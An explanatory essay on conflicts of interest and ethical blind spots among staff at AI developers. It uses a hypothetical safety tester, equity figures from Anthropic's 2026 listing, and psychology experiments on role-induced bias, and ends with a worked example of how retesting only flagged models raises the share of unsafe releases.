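# Conflicts of interest and ethical blind spots among AI developers' staff

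## What is a conflict of interest, and what is an ethical blind spot?

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or status, could sway a judgment that someone owes to others. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have long had rules about such situations. They now also arise at AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their staff hold equity (shares, options or similar stakes in their employer), and some of those people help to judge whether a new model is safe enough to launch. An ethical blind spot is a failure to notice that a decision has a moral side, or that one's own interest is shaping it. Either can occur without the other, since people can be fully aware of a conflict of interest and can miss the moral side of a decision even when they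 have no money at stake.

The judgment in question is the release decision, which covers whether to make a model available, to whom, when and with which safeguards. Practice differs between companies, but several groups usually take part. Researchers report on what the model can do. Testers, and sometimes an external evaluator (an organisation outside the company), try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Product and sales staff have a target date, lawyers and policy staff comment, and senior executives decide. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules about the safeguards they must have in place before releasing a model with a given dangerous capability. Somebody still has to judge whether the model has that capability, because test results don't always settle it.

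Suppose that job falls to a tester whose company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended computer network unaided. The launch is nine days away. The model broke in on two of her twenty test runs, but in several of the failed runs the test software crashed before the model got stuck, so the true rate may be higher. Repeating the tests properly would take three weeks. She holds equity worth several years' salary, and a successful launch will probably raise its value. She must say whether the result is a reason to delay.

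### Conflict of interest

The standard definition comes from Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. Reference pages such as TRREE's *Conflict of interest*, a glossary entry on research ethics, still reproduce it. Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as the welfare of patients or the soundness of research. Secondary interests are the other things a professional may want from the work, above all money, but also promotion, recognition, or a favour to a friend. A doctor who earns speaking fees from a drug company has a conflict of interest when choosing which drug to prescribe. The tester has one too, because her primary interest is an accurate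 account of the danger to people outside the company, and her shares are a secondary interest.

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, calls most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable, and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because people can count it, unlike ambition or friendship.

The term describes a person's circumstances and does not imply wrongdoing. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee's guidance for American medicine, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. The tester therefore has one even if her report is impeccable. If her shares do influence her judgment, Thompson regards the result as a separate and worse offence, "the victory of the wrong interest". He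 also rejects the common contrast between "actual" and "apparent" conflicts, because it implies that a conflict exists only once somebody has given way to it.

People who hear that they have a conflict often answer that they would never let money sway them. That may be true, but saying that someone has a conflict doesn't accuse them of having been swayed. A better reply is "judge my work and leave my finances out of it". The National Academies committee answered that most people affected by a professional decision can't assess the work, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. It also pointed out that many decisions are close calls, with decent reasons on either side, so whether others accept the outcome depends on whether they can trust the person who made the decision. Two break-ins out of twenty, with crashed software, is one such close call.

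Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson grades them by how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. The likelihood depends on the size of the gain relative to normal income in the profession, how long and close the tie is, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. The tester's conflict is severe by most of these measures. If she only had to run a fixed script and record a pass or a fail, her conflict would be milder even with the same shares, because she would have less to interpret. If her manager also holds shares, the manager's review would help less than it appears to, because Thompson counts reviewers as independent only if they have no conflict of their own.

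Some clashes between aims are not conflicts of interest. A doctor whose patient has a contagious disease may have to choose between the patient's confidentiality and another person's safety, either of which could reasonably come first. The committee calls this a conflict of obligation. The tester might see her own decision the same way, reasoning that the model might help hospitals and that a three-week delay might harm patients. She could be sincere and right. But her argument also favours her interests as a shareholder, so she has a conflict of interest as well as a conflict of obligation.

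### Ethical blind spots

Psychologists have several overlapping terms for the ways decent people fail to notice ethical problems or explain them away. Writers don't always distinguish between these terms.

Bounded ethicality means that people fall short of their own moral standards in predictable ways without noticing. Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005), in *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, adapted the idea from "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for the limits on human reasoning. They argue that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, and so assume that conflicts of interest are a problem for others. A teacher who marks her own son's exam may believe that she is as strict with him as with the rest of the class, yet would object if a colleague did the same.

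Ethical fading is the process by which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision and come to see the decision as purely commercial or technical. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, attribute it to self-deception, helped by euphemism and by small steps that each seem harmless. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, add that people overlook the moral elements when they focus on whatever is most relevant to their immediate goal. For example, a landlord might correctly calculate whether it is cheaper to replace an old boiler now or after it fails, without ever considering the tenants' safety.

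In motivated blindness, people overlook a fact because noticing it would be against their interests. *Ethical Breakdowns* (Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, 2011) gives the example of a manager who has just hired someone and is slower than her colleagues to notice the new employee's misconduct, particularly when it improves the employee's results. If she noticed it, she would have to admit that she made a bad hire.

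Moral disengagement is the reasoning by which people exempt their own conduct from standards they still hold. For example, an employee who thinks theft is wrong may pad his expenses and tell himself that everyone does it and that the firm underpays him. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, catalogued the methods: giving the act a worthy purpose, describing it in euphemisms, comparing it with something worse, shifting responsibility to superiors or spreading it across a group, playing down the harm, and blaming or degrading the victims. Most of his cases are wars and massacres, so applying the idea to office life takes some caution, though he includes the nuclear industry's habit of calling an explosion an "energetic disassembly". Tenbrunsel and Messick also list euphemism, which can keep some people from noticing a moral question and help others who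 have noticed it to excuse their conduct.

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who checks her messages at the wheel, arrives safely, and after enough such journeys regards the habit as safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept to describe organisations, in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she expected to find managers who had broken the rules, and was surprised to learn from the archive that they had consistently followed a decision procedure. When a group's standard has slipped, each member can still be conscientious by the group's current standard.

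Very little of this literature is about AI. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) complained that AI ethics kept producing codes of principles while ignoring bounded ethicality in the people who were supposed to apply them. He proposed cultivating virtues such as prudence and fortitude as a remedy, but didn't measure how common the problem is among developers' staff.

### Not noticing, staying silent, judging otherwise

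Say the tester writes: "Below the threshold. No reason to delay." At least three quite different things could have happened.

She may not have noticed the conflict. To her the question was statistical. Two out of twenty is a low rate, crashes are routine, and she never thought about her shares. She doesn't realize that she would have insisted on a re-run if the crashes had made the model look more dangerous than it was, so she could sincerely deny being biased.

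Or she noticed and stayed silent. She thinks the crashed runs make the result worthless and the launch should wait. But the date is fixed, her manager has made clear he wants no surprises, and her next batch of shares is due in the spring. She writes the sentence and feels bad about it.

Or she noticed the problem, weighed it and decided to go ahead. She reminded herself that she holds shares and asked what she would say if she didn't. She looked at how the two successful break-ins worked, found that both relied on a flaw long since fixed in real networks, and concluded that a re-run probably wouldn't change the answer. If she is mistaken, she made an ordinary error of judgment, and it would be unfair to call it a blind spot.

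The report contains the same sentence in each case, and critics of a company tend to assume whichever explanation suits them. But the explanations call for different responses. Promising that nobody will suffer for raising doubts could help a tester who has kept quiet about them, but it won't help one who has none.

Real cases are seldom this clear. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel cite the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision, as an example of ethical fading. Ford's executives put a dollar value on a redesign, lawsuits and lives. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that the executives saw the choice as purely a business matter, but they are inferring what other people thought decades earlier. The article also repeats a company official's remark that anyone who had told the executive Lee Iacocca about the flaw "would have been fired". Engineers had seen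 the danger in crash tests. The evidence that lower-level employees were afraid to speak up is therefore more direct than the evidence that executives overlooked the ethical issue.

People can also partly notice an ethical problem. Rees and colleagues quote a trader on Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund turned out to be a fraud. The trader and his colleagues knew that such steady returns were statistically impossible, and they wondered about it, but then "You'd stop yourself from wondering." Rees and colleagues count this as ethical fading, but the quote fits at least as well with a man who glimpsed the problem and then avoided thinking about it.

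Interviews with hospital staff have found both conditions. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a staff member recalls a clinician who found the rules for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose on arrival but said that people accept them after a while. Staff in the same study kept other concerns to themselves because they feared the consequences. A practice can also become normal among people who still see what is wrong with it. The emergency nurses in *Experiences and Coping Strategies of Emergency Department Nurses Regarding Unethical Pro‐Organizational Behavior* had accepted compromises they knew were ethically doubtful. One said that her department bans conscious patients from using their phones, supposedly because phones interfere with equipment, when the real worry is that patients will film a mistake.

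We could largely tell the three testers apart by comparing each one's report with what she would say in strict confidence, and her confidential view with the views of equally skilled testers who hold no equity and see the same data.

| The tester | Confidential view compared with her report | Confidential view compared with testers who hold no equity |
|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | The same | More lenient |
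| Stays silent | More worried | About the same |
| Judges otherwise | The same | Within their range, for reasons they can follow |

This works better over many decisions than for one, because competent people will disagree about a single ambiguous result regardless of their financial interests. If the whole team's standard has loosened, a colleague without shares will be as lenient as the tester, and only an outsider or a recent arrival will show the difference, as the newcomer did with the blood rules. The last row also doesn't rule out moral disengagement, since a person can reason carefully towards the answer that benefits them financially. It would count in the tester's favour if, before seeing any results, she had written down how she would treat crashed runs.

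Documents from the time are the next best evidence. A draft or private message containing a doubt that the final report omits suggests that the tester kept quiet about it. The absence of such messages proves little, because the tester may have had no doubts or may have avoided writing them down. Bandura observed that people in authority often arrange to stay uninformed and avoid asking obvious questions.

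What people later remember about a decision is weaker evidence. Rees and colleagues divide a decision into three stages. Beforehand, people predict that they will act on their principles. In the moment, practical concerns take over. Afterward, people remember their conduct as closer to their values than it may have been. A tester who saw no problem in the week of the launch could sincerely tell an interviewer two years later that she had been uneasy all along. This matters because much of what is publicly known about decisions inside AI developers comes from people who have since left.

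## What do AI developers' staff stand to gain or lose?

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a tester whose shares were worth only a few years' salary would be near the bottom of the range of staff shareholdings. The company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On one widely repeated estimate, its roughly 5,300 staff held equity worth $232 billion at that price, an average of about $44 million each. Most of the solid figures below come from press accounts of the prospectus that Anthropic had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in order to list.

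### How much staff hold

The $232 billion figure comes from the broadcaster CNBC, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) breaks it down. Staff held 1.77 billion options, each a right to buy a share, at an average price of $2.91. They also held more than a billion restricted stock units, which become shares once the holder has worked for long enough. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $142 billion after the cost of exercising them, and the units make up the rest. The total excludes Anthropic's seven co-founders, who each own shares worth $19 billion to $20 billion. Including them would raise the mean to about $70 million.

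Even excluding the founders, the mean is a poor estimate of what a typical employee owns. Anthropic's chief financial officer received 14 million options in 2024, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* values at around $1 billion, more than twenty times the average holding. Some newspapers nevertheless reported the average as if every employee owned that much, as in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026).

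Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 Anthropic employees hold more than $100 million, 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 5,100, or 96% of the staff, hold more than $1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. If that is right, the median employee holds more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, gives a far lower estimate of about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million.

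The two estimates are closer than they look, because Sacra counted only vested equity, which the holder has already earned, and assumed a lower company valuation. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff joined less than two years before the listing. Many of them probably have large unvested grants. Both estimates come from models, and the prospectus can't confirm either one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't disclose individual holdings.

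Joining early did more than rank to increase what employees stood to gain from their equity. Options from 2023 and before had an average exercise price of 52 cents. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage executives' calendars and expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity, which it called "a major component of the total compensation". So a junior tester who arrived in 2023 may have more money at stake in a launch than an executive who joined later and reviews her work. Thompson measures a gain relative to normal income, and by that measure her conflict could be worse than the executive's.

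### When they can sell

Newly listed companies often bar staff from selling shares for three to six months. Anthropic let everyone except the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. It will let them sell another 35% after its first results as a listed company, which will cover the 2026 financial year and should come out early in 2027.

After that, most staff must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule. According to Mint, the employee commits in writing to the number of shares she will sell, the price and the date. She can set up a plan only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and many staff must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Companies usually reserve such rules for senior executives. The rules are meant to prevent insider trading, which lets executives talk more freely to staff about the business.

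The rules also expose staff to changes in the share price while they wait. Suppose the tester sets up a plan in May to sell shares in July, and in June she gets a result that could delay a launch. The plan stops her from trading on what she knows, but she can't bring the sale forward and her proceeds depend on the price that day, so she has a reason to hope that any bad news comes out after the sale.

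Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that most of the founders' shares stay locked for longer, until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The founders may transfer up to 29% of their shares from about the spring of 2027.

A long wait before staff can sell their shares gives them a selfish reason to be careful, because they will lose money if a careless launch leads to a disaster a year later. But the share price falls only as far as investors expect the company to suffer, through lost customers, lawsuits or new regulation. Shareholders lose nothing if the model harms strangers and nobody traces the harm back to it.

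### What a delay could cost

If a safety delay cut the share price by 5%, an employee with $5 million in unsold shares would lose $250,000 on paper. That is more than the administrator in the 2024 advertisement would earn in a year. Free Press Journal, citing Fortune, reports base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, at Anthropic. For them, the loss would equal roughly three and a half to eight and a half months' base pay. Someone with the average holding of $44 million would lose $2.2 million from the same fall.

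The 5% is an assumption, because Anthropic's shares haven't traded for long enough to show how investors respond to a safety delay. They might barely react. The price can also move by more than 5% for other reasons. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 amid a general market sell-off, which cut the value of the average holding by nearly $8 million. A paper loss also does no lasting damage if the price recovers before she sells.

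A tester usually doesn't decide on a delay alone. But if the wording of one sentence in her report would raise the chance of a delay from 10% to 50%, that wording would still cost her a large sum, an expected $100,000 (40% of the $250,000 she would lose from a delay).

She could also lose money from a launch. Suppose an accident would cut the share price by 40% and the delay would certainly prevent it. If her shares were all she cared about, she would favour the delay only when she put the chance of an accident above one in eight, because an eighth of 40% is 5%, the same as her loss from the delay. The people whom the accident would hurt might reasonably want the delay even at one in a thousand. With these made-up figures, her shares give her a reason to avoid disasters, but a much weaker one than the public has.

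### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI is still private, so its staff depend on share sales that the company arranges. In 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. It had arranged sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. These are large sums, but they come at intervals and at a price based on funding rounds, so a safety delay at OpenAI doesn't reduce anyone's wealth overnight. It could lower the next valuation, or the price at which the company eventually lists. (OpenAI's former exit agreements, which put leavers' equity at risk if they criticised the company, were a separate pressure.)

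Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has linked the date of that listing to safety. In June he told staff that progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for longer, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. In September he ruled out listing in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" going public then would be ill-advised, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

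If OpenAI's leaders delayed the IPO mainly for safety reasons, they put caution ahead of a very large payday for their staff. But they also had commercial reasons. The Decoder noted in June that OpenAI was burning cash and that Anthropic's growth looked stronger. By December OpenAI had cut the target valuation for its latest fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, and until then its staff have even more reason than usual to want good news.

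Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta builds its models in-house. Both companies have long been publicly traded and pay many staff partly in shares. Neither publishes what its AI researchers hold as a group, so comparisons must rest on how the companies make their money. Both still get most of their revenue from advertising, and a delay to one model would probably move their share prices less than Anthropic's. A researcher with $5 million in Alphabet shares therefore has a milder conflict over a single launch than one with $5 million in Anthropic shares, unless her bonus or promotion depends on it. People whom a company badly wants can still receive enormous sums. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49% of the start-up Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

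### Stakes other than money

The same article includes salaries from 2025 visa filings, which ranged from $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI and from $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 at Anthropic. The companies made these filings to employ foreign workers on H-1B visas, which require an employer as sponsor. An H-1B worker who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States. She may therefore have far more to lose by annoying her manager than a colleague who owns the same shares but doesn't need a visa.

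Other stakes are harder to count. Research on the most capable models takes computing power that few universities can afford, and often access to models that nobody outside the company can use, so a researcher who leaves may have to abandon a problem she has worked on for years. Status matters too. Engineers admire people who built something famous, and product teams might stop asking for a tester's opinion if she is known for holding up launches. Her colleagues may also be her friends, and a delay could spoil months of their work.

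It's hard to know how much any of this influences staff. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would be giving up, by which he meant money. Money could explain the low turnover, but so could staff liking their jobs and believing in their work.

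Many staff evidently do believe in their company's mission. Anthropic described devotion to its mission as an advantage in recruiting, and listed drift from the mission among the risks to the company, in its prospectus, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary. Such belief may well make a tester more careful, because she joined to prevent harm, but it can also give her a reason to favor a launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a successful company can set an example of safe conduct for the rest of the industry. He said on the day of the listing that this "works best when driven from the front of the pack". A tester who agrees with him will worry that a three-week delay might let a less careful rival get ahead. She may be right, but her job is to report how dangerous the model is, and her hopes for the company,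 however unselfish, are a secondary interest in Thompson's sense.

Charitable plans can also increase employees' interest in the share price. Anthropic matches donations of shares. For employees who joined before 17 May 2024, who can pledge up to half of their vested shares, the company adds three times the amount pledged. Later joiners can pledge up to a quarter and get an equal match. Suppose an early employee has $5 million in vested shares and pledges half. She keeps $2.5 million, and her charities get $10 million. If the match rises and falls with the share price, a 5% drop now costs her $125,000 and her charities $500,000. Her personal stake has halved, but the total she cares about has grown from $5 million to $12.5 million.

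An employee who plans to spend the money on malaria nets could believe that a delay would lead to deaths, and it would be hard to call that greed. Pledging also gives staff some influence. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that staff receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. These shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits.

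### The founders' pledge and the interview question

Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. At the listing price, that would leave each of them with about $4 billion. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Even if all seven founders keep their pledges, one who intends to give away $15 billion may still want to give away $16 billion, for the same reason as the employee with the malaria nets. The pledges are better evidence that the founders don't want the money for themselves than that the share price doesn't influence them.

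Axios reported that Amodei was concerned that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. It also reported that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. An anonymous candidate on Blind, a forum for employees, said they wouldn't be happy with that outcome. The candidate's account is unverified, and both Axios reports reached Free Press Journal through Fortune, so they are not first-hand.

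The question probably does some good, because it warns newcomers that they might have to give up a fortune and may put off people who would resent doing so. But it is a weak test of character, because any well-prepared candidate can guess the right answer and give it without sacrificing anything. The candidate doesn't own the shares yet, and the sort of hopeful prediction that Rees and colleagues describe would have to remain true several years later, with several million dollars at stake.

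According to Hindustan Times, Amodei also promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." But thezvi thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of its work and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. The tone may be due to the prospectus being a legal document for investors. But those investors now own part of the company, and the staff's wealth depends on what they will pay for it.

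### Do senior staff still work for money?

Many people in the industry would say that money matters little to its leaders, who could have retired years ago and would live no differently with another few million dollars. In Big Technology's profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei says that he grew up wanting to discover "fundamental scientific truth" and ignored the dot-com boom around him. Early staff have also had chances to sell their shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million of shares from each person who had been there for two years. In April 2026, current and former staff were among the shareholders who sold the company another $4.66 billion of shares.

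There is much truth in this. In the example above, someone with $100 million would lose $5 million and might notice no change in her daily life, while a colleague with $1 million would lose $50,000 and might have to delay buying a house. Judging temptation by the size of a holding would rank these two people in the wrong order.

People who don't need more money can still care whether the shares go up. The share price is a public measure of how well the company is doing, which founders tend to care about a great deal, and people who plan to give their money away can always find a use for more of it. Senior staff's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, even when they are sincere. Amodei may be entirely right about himself, but outsiders cannot check this.

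The objection also covers only part of the workforce. Reports of Hill's estimates differ over whether the 2,800 people with more than $10 million include the 600 with more than $100 million. Either way, at least about 2,000 staff have less than $10 million before tax, and they haven't yet earned some of it. The typical home sold in San Francisco in October 2026 cost $1.7 million. Recent hires probably make up much of the group with less than $10 million, and some of them will be running the tests that senior colleagues base their decisions on.

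## How can an honest person fail to notice a conflict of interest?

The tester who sees only a statistical question sincerely believes what she writes when she reports "Below the threshold". Psychologists have studied how an interest could shape a sincere belief mostly through laboratory experiments in which they assign people a side at random and then ask them for an impartial judgment. They assign sides at random because, outside the laboratory, people often choose one they already agree with. A tester may have joined her company because she thought its models were safe, in which case her confidence would reveal little about the effect of her shares.

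None of the experiments below involved AI developers. Most participants were students, and they stood to gain or lose a few dollars or a few points towards a grade.

### Taking a side in a lawsuit

In the best-known of these experiments, pairs of people argued over a road accident. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer reported it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), and Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One participant played a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had read them. A Texas judge had read the same file and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the award and earned an extra dollar if the guess was within $5,000.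 The pair then had 30 minutes to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without an agreement. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

The experimenters told some people which side they were on before they opened the file. Others read the file and guessed the award first, then learned their side just before the negotiation. The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, although both groups had the same file and incentives. Autor explains the design by saying that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it.

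Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit with 98 business students. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without special instructions, the motorcyclist expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than the driver did. The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by about $4,700, and one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26. So the students could see the weaknesses in their own case when they were made to look for them. In the researchers' earlier work, telling participants about the bias had no effect. Those participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune.

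The effect on settlements has held up less well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems generous. They also found that the drop in settlements came entirely from participants weighing the legal arguments in their own favor. That fits the original explanation, but it's hard to be confident about the cause of such a small drop.

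There is better evidence that taking a side changes what people predict. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) analyzed a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one playing the judge. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The judges fell in between. In most of the classes, the students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

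The real Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so nobody knows the right answer, but Spamann points out that he doesn't need it. Participants were assigned sides at random, so if the two groups make systematically different predictions about the same case, at least one group must be wrong. A developer could check its testers the same way without knowing whether any particular model was dangerous.

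In two of the semesters, half the students also saw a reminder that their role as advocates was over and that they should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

### Paying people to be accurate

The law students may have had no particular reason to try. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes two experiments that gave participants a reason. In each, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. The agents first told their clients what they thought the company was worth. They then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. An agent earned $3 if the private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimate from a panel of eight accounting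 and finance professors.

In one experiment, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the other, with new participants, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. If the agents had been exaggerating to please their clients, they should have stopped when they were paid for accuracy and the clients couldn't see their answers. Their valuations still differed, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed them.

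The agents knew that their role influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. In the experiment with the wider gap, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Those estimates account for only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. Similarly, a tester who says she allows for the influence of her shares may be telling the truth, yet allow for only an eighth of it.

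Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on the fixed fee, who gained nothing from a biased answer, leaned towards their client. The researchers concluded that answering to someone with a stake in the outcome had influenced the agents more than money had.

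If that is right, a tester with no shares at all could still lean towards a launch because her manager and colleagues want it.

It would be a mistake to conclude that equity does no harm. Each experiment had only 56 agents, and splitting them between three pay schemes left too few in each to detect a modest effect. An experiment that pays people a few dollars also can't show what $5 million would do to them. The effect of taking a side is on firmer ground, since it appeared in both experiments and Spamann found a similar one in a larger group doing a different task. (Another experiment in the 2010 paper found a modest bias among professional auditors.)

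### From an interest to a sincere mistake

Suppose the tester hopes the launch will go ahead. She reads the log of a run in which the model failed to break in, sees nothing odd, and moves on. When she reads the log of a run in which it succeeded, she asks whether someone set up the network wrongly or the instructions gave away a password. These are good questions, and sometimes the answer is yes. But she is looking for a reason not to accept this result, whereas she accepted the one she hoped for because nothing looked wrong. Had she examined the failed runs as closely, she might have noticed that some of them crashed before the model got stuck.

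Two years later she remembers the weekend she spent tracing a fault in the network, but not the checks she never made. If anyone asks whether she was careful, she can give an accurate list of what she checked.

The experiments support the early part of this story better than the end. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of the pair's own and their co-authors' studies, traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. The business students who listed their weaknesses fit this explanation, because they had the evidence all along but neglected it until they had to write it down. On how people later see their own conduct, The Psychologist reports that researchers repeated an older study of the "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people, and found it among students in Hong Kong and in two American samples of 303 and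 621 people. But that is a general belief in one's own fairness rather than a memory of a particular week, and none of these experiments tested what people later remembered of their checks.

Psychologists also disagree about whether wishful thinking contributes much to the bias. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the bias persists after people have given up the role and any reason to favor it. They may have arranged the facts into a coherent story while in the role, and then found it hard to see them any other way. In that case, a tester who sold her shares the day before she wrote her report would probably reach the same verdict as if she had kept them.

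Expectations alone can also influence an investigation. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which mock detectives questioned people about the theft of $100. Some detectives heard beforehand that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were, which substantially affected whom they judged guilty. A tester whose last six models turned out to be harmless may likewise expect the seventh to be harmless, regardless of her financial interests.

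### Retesting only the bad news

Uneven scrutiny can do a lot of damage even if every check is sensible. As an invented example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 300 are unsafe. Its test flags 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Assume repeated tests are independent, so an error on one doesn't make the same error more likely on the next.

If the developer tests each model once and releases those that pass, it releases 60 of the 300 unsafe models (20%) and 560 of the 700 safe ones. Of the 620 models released, 9.7% are unsafe.

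Now suppose the staff retest every flagged model and release it if the second result is clear. They have a good reason to retest, because 140 of the 380 flags are false alarms. The second test clears 112 of those 140 safe models, but it also clears 48 of the 240 unsafe models that were flagged. As a result, 108 unsafe models now pass, which is 36% of all the unsafe models and 13.8% of the 780 models released.

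The retest cleared 160 flagged models, and 48 of them (30%) are unsafe, the same proportion as before any testing. With this test, one flag and one clear result cancel out, so the developer knows no more about these models than if it had never tested them. If it wouldn't release an untested model, it has no reason to release these.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models held back | Unsafe share of released models |
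|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model once | 20% | 20% | 9.7% |
| Retest flagged models only, and release if the second test is clear | 36% | 4% | 13.8% |
| Test every model twice, and let any flag block release | 4% | 36% | 2.6% |
| Test every model three times, and go by the majority | 10.4% | 10.4% | 4.7% |

Testing every model twice and blocking release after any flag lets through only 12 unsafe models, but it holds back 252 safe ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm an unsafe model does and how much good a safe one does. Testing every model three times and going by the majority result reduces both kinds of error but requires many more tests. So the problem is retesting only the models that failed, not retesting itself.

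Nobody in the example lies. The staff can truthfully write "flagged at first, cleared on retest" beside each of the 160 models, and a manager who reads only one report will probably find it reassuring. The bias becomes visible only when someone asks how often the staff retest models that passed.

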